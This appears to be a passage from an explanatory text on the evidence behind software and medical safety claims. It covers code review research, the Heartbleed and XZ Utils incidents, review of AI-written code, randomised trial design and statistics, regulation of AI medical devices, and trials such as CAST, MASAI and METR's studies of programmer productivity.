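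In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied what code review achieves at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The most common main reason for doing reviews was to find defects, which 44% of programmers ranked first. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most of the defects were simple logic errors, and five comments were about security.

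The main difficulty in code review was understanding someone else's change. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. Many described that feedback as deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects.

Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 developers at Google about the review of a recent change. Only two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review valuable. Google had introduced it mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each working day, so if two in 44 were typical, reviews would also find about 900 bugs a day, which would be useful. But with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

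Comments and opinions do not show how many defects the reviewers missed. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) examined defects found after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It estimated that components with many unreviewed changes had up to two additional defects, and that components whose reviewers had participated little, for example by approving changes without discussion, had up to five. The study was observational, and a team in a hurry may both skimp on review and write worse code. Still, it gives a buyer a reason to ask what the reviewers said, as well as whether they approved.

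### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and getting a copy back. The Heartbleed bug was that the code did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys.

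The published standard for the function requires the receiver to discard such messages. A second developer reviewed the code before it entered OpenSSL at the end of 2011, and he too overlooked the missing check. Released versions lacked the check for two years, until researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the problem in 2014.

Reviewers find it easier to judge the lines on the screen than to notice that one is missing. Fagan reported that most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were omissions, and one of his checklists has a section on what might be missing, including tests of input values. A reviewer who used such a list with the standard at hand would have had a good chance of catching Heartbleed.

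Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in most versions of Linux. From 2021 Jia Tan contributed useful changes to the project and gradually gained the right to publish releases, then in early 2024 released two versions that could let an attacker run commands on other people's machines through the remote login service. Jia Tan hid the malicious program in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that started unpacking it was in the release packages but not in the public source repository, so a reviewer could have read all the source code in the repository without seeing the script. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the bad releases.

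To catch this attack, someone had to rebuild the package from the reviewed source and check that it matched the published one, because reading the repository more carefully would have been a weak defence. Requiring a second person to approve each release would also help, unless the attacker controls that person's account too.

### Reading the pump's requirement

All four members of Fagan's team are programmers or testers. Such a team could find two of the infusion pump's planted faults. Reviewers use Fagan's code checklist to check whether each branch tests the correct condition, which should draw their attention to the exclusive-or. They use his design checklist to check whether something can interrupt the program while it is changing a queue, and whether a lock protects the queue. The timing fault is the same kind of problem, with a stop flag in place of a queue.

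The team would probably miss the unit error, because the code matches the requirement, which sets the limit at 10 millilitres an hour. A pharmacist can find the error without seeing any code, because she knows the limit should be in milligrams. The developer should ask her to read the requirement before anyone writes tests or proofs based on it.

A nurse at the same meeting might predict that staff will routinely confirm the override if the alarm sounds too often. Somebody would have to observe them on the ward to find out whether they do.

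### Independence as a formal requirement

The aviation standard DO-178C requires independence for many objectives at its higher levels. For verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer, or in some cases a tool, checks the item. That person may be a colleague who reports to the same manager. For quality assurance staff, who check that the project followed its plans and standards, independence also includes the authority to have problems corrected.

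A colleague can catch a mistake that the author has repeatedly missed, but shares the pressure to deliver if the whole company is under it. An outside assessor has less reason to give in to that pressure, but usually knows the product less well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the company whose work they approve also pays their salaries. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with their work.

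### Independent checks on clinical trials

Before investigators enrol anyone in a drug trial, an ethics committee must approve the protocol. In the US, the committee needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether people will understand what they are agreeing to. Most software developers can try a new version on the public without approval from anyone outside their company.

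ICH E6(R3), the 2025 version of the international guideline on good clinical practice, covers checks during and after a trial. The sponsor, usually the drug company, has monitors who follow the trial. It may also send auditors, who must be independent of the routine monitoring. The regulator can send inspectors to the hospitals and the sponsor. Inspectors compare the reported data with the original medical records, which can show whether a patient existed, gave consent and had the reported outcome.

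The FDA also obtains the data on each patient, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. Around 1980, FDA reviewers examined the individual deaths in the research on sulfinpyrazone, a drug that had appeared to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. They found that the investigators had classified causes of death unreliably and excluded some patients after they had died. The apparent benefit depended on those decisions, so the FDA did not approve the drug for this use. Readers could hardly have discovered these problems from the totals in the published article.

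A software assessor who receives only a coverage percentage and a list of passed tests is in much the same position as those readers. To do what the FDA's statisticians do, the assessor would need to get the source code and the tests, rebuild the program, rerun the tests and write new ones. This should be easier than reanalysing a trial, because every copy of the program is the same.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

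All these checks take skilled people's time, and AI now produces code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of changes each engineer completed, using AI. By April 2026 the company had reached that goal, and it labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

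| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the 89% applies to early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and McIntosh and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about such reviews.

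Developers did not reverse a larger share of code changes than before. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out other problems, because their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. A bug like Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years, would not have shown up in these measures. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

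The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

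### How people judge AI-written changes

Reviewers could compensate by being stricter with AI-written code, and many say they are. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one.

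Controlled experiments give less support for this. In one, described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In a third, 28 students inspected and repaired code differently once they knew that a language model had written it.

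The experiments used small, artificial tasks, and the survey recorded what people say they do. The finding about complexity matters most for a safety claim, because a reviewer who intends to be strict can still approve a wrong change that is hard to follow. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were also longer, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for other changes.

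### AI reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Developers increasingly use AI to review code as well as to write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own.

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose a program has 20 faults and each reviewer finds 80% of them. One reviewer leaves four faults. Two reviewers who miss faults independently leave about one, but if the second is a copy that misses the same faults, four remain.

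Agreement between reviewers can also make a program look cleaner than it is. Engineers sometimes estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If reviewer A finds eight faults, reviewer B finds six, and four are the same, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). Together they have found ten, so about two remain. If two copies of one model report the same eight faults, the estimated total is eight, with none remaining, however many both missed.

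Researchers have little direct evidence on how often this happens. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, asserts that a model reviewing its own code has the same blind spots it had when writing it, but does not measure this. In the paper's experiment, a quality engineer listed eight problems in five files from AI agent projects. A Claude model reviewed the files under two sets of instructions and missed the same three problems both times. All three were defects in a document, such as text that broke off mid-section. Eight problems are too few to support a general conclusion, and Kwon could not reproduce the experiment's main result, an advantage for more structured instructions.

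*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Claude agents wrote the code, and separate Claude agents reviewed it without seeing the conversation that had produced it. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the writers and reviewers may have shared blind spots. They also found problems unrelated to the choice of model. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result.

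The operator had faults put back deliberately to see whether the tests would catch them. Developers can test an AI reviewer the same way, by planting mistakes that the model writing the code is known to make and comparing the reviewer's results with those of a different model and a person. For the pump, they could check whether the reviewer questions the limit of 10 millilitres an hour, which it is unlikely to do unless someone gives it the pharmacist's limit.

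## Running a controlled clinical trial

It takes a trial to find out whether the infusion pump's alarm prevents harm, because neither a nurse nor a programmer can tell from the pump's documents. Most of the procedure in a confirmatory trial, usually a phase III trial, exists to keep the comparison between groups of patients fair.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that the report of a randomised trial should cover. Its companion, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives the reasons for each item and collects studies of how often published reports omit it. A reader can use both documents to check a trial step by step.

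### Choosing and assigning the patients

Investigators first decide who can take part. Strict criteria keep out people the treatment might harm, but they also limit which patients the result applies to. Investigators should fix the criteria in the protocol, since otherwise they could later exclude the kinds of patients who did badly. A reader can catch this by comparing the article with the protocol. In a German sample of 75 trial publications, 85% had changed the criteria and 41% had added new ones.

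A computer then assigns each patient to a group at random. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is (selection bias). Random assignment balances the groups on average, even for characteristics that nobody has measured. Some investigators use the word "random" for methods that are not random, such as alternating between treatments or going by date of birth, and many describe no method. If 1,000 patients split into exactly 500 and 500, the investigators probably used blocks, in which, say, four of every eight patients go to each group, because simple randomisation would produce that tie only about once in 40 trials. The article should mention this use of blocks.

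Random assignment fails if the doctor who enrols patients can find out which treatment comes next, because she can hold back a frail patient until the next place is in the placebo group. Investigators prevent this by concealing the allocation, usually with a central computer that reveals each assignment only after the patient has joined. Sealed envelopes are less secure, since staff can hold them up to the light. Assigning patients in small blocks is also risky when everyone can see the treatments. If each block of four has two places for the drug and two for placebo, a doctor who has seen drug, drug and placebo knows that the next patient will get placebo. Trials with poor or unclear concealment report larger benefits than others, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Yet in an evaluation of more than 176,000 trials, only 19% of those from 2010 to 2018 reported how the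 investigators concealed the allocation.

### Blinding, follow-up and analysis

Blinding protects the trial after patients are assigned, as concealment does before. A patient who knows that she is taking the new drug may report less pain, and a doctor who knows it may look harder for improvement. Drug companies therefore make the placebo look and taste like the drug. An article reporting a trial should name the people who were blinded, not just call the trial "double-blind". When researchers surveyed the investigators of 200 trials with that label, they found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded. Blinding matters most when someone has to judge the outcome, as with pain, and least when the outcome is death from any cause.

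Investigators also have to find out what happened to every patient in the trial. Patients often leave because they feel worse, so a drug can look good because the patients it didn't help are gone. The CONSORT flow diagram shows how many people entered each group, left it, and were counted in the result. If more patients are missing from one group than from the other, readers have reason to doubt the result.

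For the same reason, investigators analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. If investigators analyse fewer patients than they randomised, they lose some of the protection that randomisation provides.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of the heart drug lorcainide in which 48 patients with suspected heart attacks received the drug and 47 received a placebo. By six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against severe heart rhythm disturbances, which they found at six weeks in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. This comparison left out patients who had died or were missing, so it covered only half of those assigned to lorcainide.

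### Interim looks and the monitoring committee

Large trials can take years, and investigators should not go on giving patients a placebo, or a harmful drug, once the answer is clear. They therefore plan a few interim analyses. The trouble is that every extra look gives chance another opportunity. With five evenly spaced looks at the usual 5% threshold, a useless treatment will seem to have an effect at some point about 14% of the time. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19%, which is the figure for ten looks.)

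Investigators can limit false positives from repeated analyses by setting a stricter threshold for the early ones. In one design, they would stop at either of two interim analyses only if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. They could then use a threshold of 4.9% at the final analysis and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

An independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the interim results. Its members can see the results by group while the people running the trial stay blinded, and they can recommend stopping because the treatment works, because it does harm, or because the trial is unlikely to show anything. There is good reason to distrust a trial that stopped early for benefit without a rule written beforehand. Even with a rule, such trials tend to overstate the benefit, because they stop when the results happen to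 look especially good.

The last step is to report the trial. The 2025 version of the CONSORT reporting checklist adds items on who was included in each analysis, how the investigators handled missing data, how they assessed harms, and where others can get the data. In a review covering 16,604 trials, reports in journals that endorse CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items, although more careful investigators may prefer those journals. A complete report can still describe a badly designed trial, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality.

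### How many patients the pump trial needs

An overdose, the endpoint suggested earlier for the pump, is only a stand-in for harm, since many patients tolerate one. The investigators might instead count patients harmed by a dosing error and keep overdoses as a secondary outcome.

Suppose that dosing errors harm 10% of patients on pumps without the alarm, and the investigators want to detect a fall to 7%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients needed in each group is

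n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.07. The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

or about 2,700 patients in all. The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects are expensive to detect. For a fall from 10% to 9%, each group would need about 13,500 patients.

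This calculation treats patients as independent, but the investigators can hardly give neighbouring patients different pumps. A nurse who learned to dismiss the alarm at one bed would carry the habit to the next, and she might check doses more carefully on the pumps without it. It is better to randomise whole wards. Patients on one ward share nurses and routines, however, so their outcomes resemble each other, and each additional patient from the same ward adds less information. With 50 patients per ward and an intra-ward correlation of 0.02 (2% of the variation in outcomes lies between wards), the sample must grow by a factor of

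1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

Fifty patients on one ward therefore provide about as much information as 25 independent patients. Each group now needs about 2,670 patients, or 54 wards, so the whole trial needs 108 wards and 5,400 patients.

In a ward trial, staff who know which wards have the alarm could send riskier patients there, so the investigators should count every eligible patient on each ward rather than let staff choose whom to include. The investigators can't blind the nurses, who hear the alarm, but they can blind the doctors who judge from the records whether a dosing error harmed a patient, provided someone first removes any mention of the alarm.

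### The override fault

Suppose the developer has corrected the pump's other three faults, and the trial finds harm in 270 of 2,700 patients without the alarm and 267 of 2,700 with it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data after allowing for the wards, runs from 2.4 fewer harmed patients per 100 with the alarm to 2.1 more. The alarm may have a small benefit, but the fall of three per 100 that the investigators were looking for is now implausible.

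None of the earlier evidence would have stopped this pump, because the pump does what its specification requires. The log of overrides would have raised a suspicion, but data from real pumps show that such logs are hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts that they could override. The alerts may still be useful, because staff did not go ahead as programmed after the other 3.6%, about 136,000 alerts, and some of those decisions may have saved lives. The researchers, who work for a pump manufacturer, could not tell whether any did, because they had no information on what happened to the patients.

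One remedy is a hard limit that staff cannot override. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff in a neonatal intensive care unit overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but hard limits blocked 160 attempts to give too much, some of them many times the maximum dose. However, nurses can often get around hard limits by programming the pump in a basic mode without dose checks, so a developer who adds one would need another trial of the changed treatment to claim that it prevents harm.

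### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The number of alerts is a surrogate for what the hospital cares about. Medicine's best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths, but nobody had shown that they did.

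Enrolment began in June 1987. Before randomising patients, the investigators gave them one of three drugs openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, which was the surrogate outcome. By March 1989 it had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators randomised only those patients to the drug or a placebo.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. By then, after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, according to the abstract reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

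| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for a year would have seen about two deaths instead of one, while heart recordings would have shown the treatment working. The doctor would have had no reason to blame the drug, since these patients were known to be at risk.

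Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the danger. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped testing it too because of excess deaths, as Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records.

The extra beats were measured correctly, but a drug has many effects, and a surrogate is a safe guide only if it reflects all the important ones. Another example comes from a randomised trial of a breathing device for heart failure patients whose breathing repeatedly pauses during sleep. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* reports that patients who used the device had more deaths from heart disease. Trials have also shown unexpected benefits. According to *Have the Findings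 from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, such results led to the widespread use of beta-blockers, which slow the heart, in heart failure.

### Mechanisms and observational data

Philosophers of medicine often cite the arrhythmia trial to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Holman instead sees the episode as a case of massive bias from drug company sponsorship, and argues that it does not settle which kind of evidence is better. His argument has some merit, because the failed reasoning rested on one link, from extra beats to sudden death, with little attention to what else the drugs did to a damaged heart. A fuller account of the mechanism might have prompted more caution. But the investigators could not explain the excess deaths even after the trial, so probably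 no one could have predicted them.

Investigators need to understand mechanisms to decide which drugs are worth a trial and at what dose. For some faults, knowing the mechanism is enough. An engineer can trace each step by which the infusion pump loses a stop request when new data overwrite it, and can reproduce the fault, so demonstrating it doesn't require a trial of 5,400 patients. The override fault is different because its mechanism includes how nurses behave.

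Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning any treatment, are the main alternative when a trial would be unethical. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to smoke for thirty years, or give thalidomide to pregnant women to confirm that it causes birth defects. In both cases, the harm was so much more common among those exposed that ordinary differences between people could not explain it. Observational data also help when a trial would take too long, such as when a side effect appears decades later.

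Observational studies are less reliable for moderate effects, because the people who receive a treatment usually differ from those who do not. A German patient registry showed no increase in deaths with the breathing device. The device may be safe for the kinds of patients whose doctors chose it, or those doctors may have chosen healthier patients. The registry alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

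### How often drugs fail, and what trials cost

The success rates of drugs in development are a rough measure of how far regulators can trust the evidence that precedes a confirmatory trial. The US trade association BIO and two partner firms published the following figures in 2021 for drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that moved on to the next stage |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% |
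| Phase II | 29% |
| Phase III | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 91% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 8% of drugs entering phase I won approval. The phase III rate matters most here because about four in ten drugs that enter that phase go no further, even though the company has laboratory results, a plausible mechanism and promising data from patients, and has decided to pay for a large trial. Some stop for commercial reasons, so the share that fails for lack of benefit or because of harm is smaller.

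Confirmatory trials cost less than many people assume. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016, Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial cost $19 million, and that half cost between $12 million and $33 million. Prices have risen since, and long trials with thousands of patients cost far more. The estimates also exclude losses from delay, which can matter more than the trial's cost to a company whose patent is running out, and to patients if the drug works.

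### What a trial leaves open

Even a large trial is usually too small to find rare harms, as the 3/n rule shows, and investigators do not always look carefully for common ones. Of the reports on 184 drug trials published in leading journals in 2015 and 2016, 28% gave no details of how investigators had collected data on harms. Much of what doctors know about side effects comes from monitoring after approval.

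Results may also not hold for patients unlike those in the trial. The arrhythmia trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors later avoided flecainide in patients with many other kinds of heart disease, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence. The trial does not show that flecainide is safe for those patients either. Without another trial, a doctor has to rely on observational data and knowledge of how the drug acts.

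Long-term effects are a third gap, since most trials end before most patients stop needing treatment. The pump's alarm might work only while it is new, if nurses respond to it carefully in the first month but start overriding it in the third. Investigators who followed each ward for four weeks would then report a benefit that had disappeared by the time other hospitals bought the pump. They could guard against this by running the trial for a year and comparing the early months with the late ones.

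### Online A/B tests

Software companies also run randomised experiments, on a larger scale than medicine can. In an online A/B test, a program shows one version of a page to a random half of users and another to the rest, and the company compares the groups by, for example, how many people buy something. A large site can enrol a million people in days. Nobody can steer a user into one group, because the computer makes the assignment.

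Engineers also check the group sizes, as readers of a clinical trial should. If an even split of a million users ends with 505,000 in one group and 495,000 in the other, chance is not a credible explanation. One version may be crashing before it can record the visit. If so, the company is comparing only the users for whom each version worked, which is the same mistake the lorcainide investigators made with patients.

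However, companies seldom commit publicly to one endpoint in advance. A team can watch the results on a dashboard and stop the test when they look good, or switch from purchases to clicks if purchases do not change. Some companies have internal rules against this, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows them. Clicks are also a surrogate endpoint, and a design that gets more of them may not serve users any better.

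Outside oversight is rarer still. In 2012 Facebook altered how many positive and negative posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, to see whether the users' own posts became more positive or negative. The users did not know they were taking part. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study, but the university's ethics board decided its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

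## Trials of medical software and of people using AI

Medical software, such as a program that reads scans or recommends a dose, has to satisfy both engineers, who can test its code, and doctors, who need to know whether it improves patients' care. Regulators routinely ask for the engineering evidence, but they ask for clinical trials much less often than they do for drugs.

### What regulators ask for

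The international standard IEC 62304 describes how developers should plan, build, test and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes.

| Class | Worst harm a failure could cause | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Plan the work, write requirements, test the finished software, track changes and problems |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also design the architecture, verify each unit and test the units together |
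| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for every unit |

The infusion pump's stop function belongs in Class C. A developer can sometimes lower the class by adding protection outside the software, such as the hardware circuits that kept the Therac-20's beam off. Unlike DO-178C, IEC 62304 sets no coverage target, so a Class C program can comply without MC/DC. The standard also doesn't cover validation of the finished device, even when the device is entirely software.

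The FDA accepts conformity with IEC 62304 as part of a developer's evidence. In its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks for a risk analysis, requirements, system tests and a list of unresolved bugs. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, it also asks for the detailed design and the tests of individual units. The FDA judges that danger without counting any safeguards, so the pump's developer could not avoid the extra documents by arguing that a nurse would hear the alarm.

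The FDA may also ask for clinical evidence, depending on the device's purpose and its route to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies. But more than 96% of AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7. On this route, the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new study of patients. For software that reads scans, the evidence may be a test on stored scans with known diagnoses.

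A device with no equivalent on the market can face a harder test. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. Its developers set the accuracy it had to reach, then enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It met that standard, correctly flagging about 87% of patients who had the disease and clearing about 90% of those who did not. The study needed no control group because expert readers could establish who had the disease, which made them the oracle.

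### How many AI devices have trial evidence

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices. Of these studies, 193 were retrospective (they used data collected earlier), 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. Another 218 summaries stated that no such study had been done. About one device in 75 therefore had a randomised study on record. The true number may be higher, since public summaries can omit studies that the FDA saw.

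According to a report in Medical Device Network (2025), the FDA had authorised 1,250 AI devices. The agency believes, according to the same report, that retrospective tests provide a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital.

*The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices in which many recalls came within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested. This does not show that testing prevents recalls, because one would also need to know how many of the devices that stayed on the market had been tested.

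Stored data can be enough to support a narrow claim, such as that a program measures heart size as accurately as a technician does, but not a claim that patients do better when their doctors use the program.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, built a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. The company developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. That figure is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

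*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently tested a model that hundreds of hospitals had already adopted. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold studied, it missed 67% of sepsis cases yet flagged 18% of all stays. Only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, which gives staff good reason to ignore the alerts.

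*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) gives a likely reason for the gap. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. This looks like prediction on stored records, but it is of little use to a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

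Epic disputed the 2021 study. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Neither Michigan study was a trial, so they show how accurate the warnings were but not whether the warnings helped or harmed anyone.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best example so far of what a randomised trial can add. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 of them.

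In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those with a 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The women and the staff who took the mammograms did not know which group a woman was in, but the radiologists had to know.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
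|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of cancers found at screening is only a surrogate endpoint, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The primary endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between a clear screening result and the next appointment. If a radiologist working alone with the program misses dangerous tumours, many of those tumours should turn up as interval cancers.

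Gommers and colleagues published this final result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning whether AI was no worse than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%, would allow. The interval's upper limit of 1.18 is just below the 1.20 set by that margin.

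The trial shows that using AI could save nearly half the reading work without a large loss of safety. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, since the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase. The trial tested one program in one country over one round of screening, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Still, no test on stored mammograms could have settled the main question, because a radiologist may look less carefully at an image once a program has given it a low score.

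### Trials of people using language models

The effects of a language model also depend on what people do with it. Researchers can measure these effects by randomly choosing who may use the model, or which tasks they may use it for.

METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested programmers using AI in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a survey of their opinions would have wrongly shown that AI saved time.

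METR's follow-up, which started in August 2025 with newer tools, shows that such a trial can quickly become hard to run. Among programmers from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. But some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded in February 2026 that the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates, and changed the trial's design.

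In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues studied the possible danger that language models could help novices do laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of these tasks over eight weeks, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

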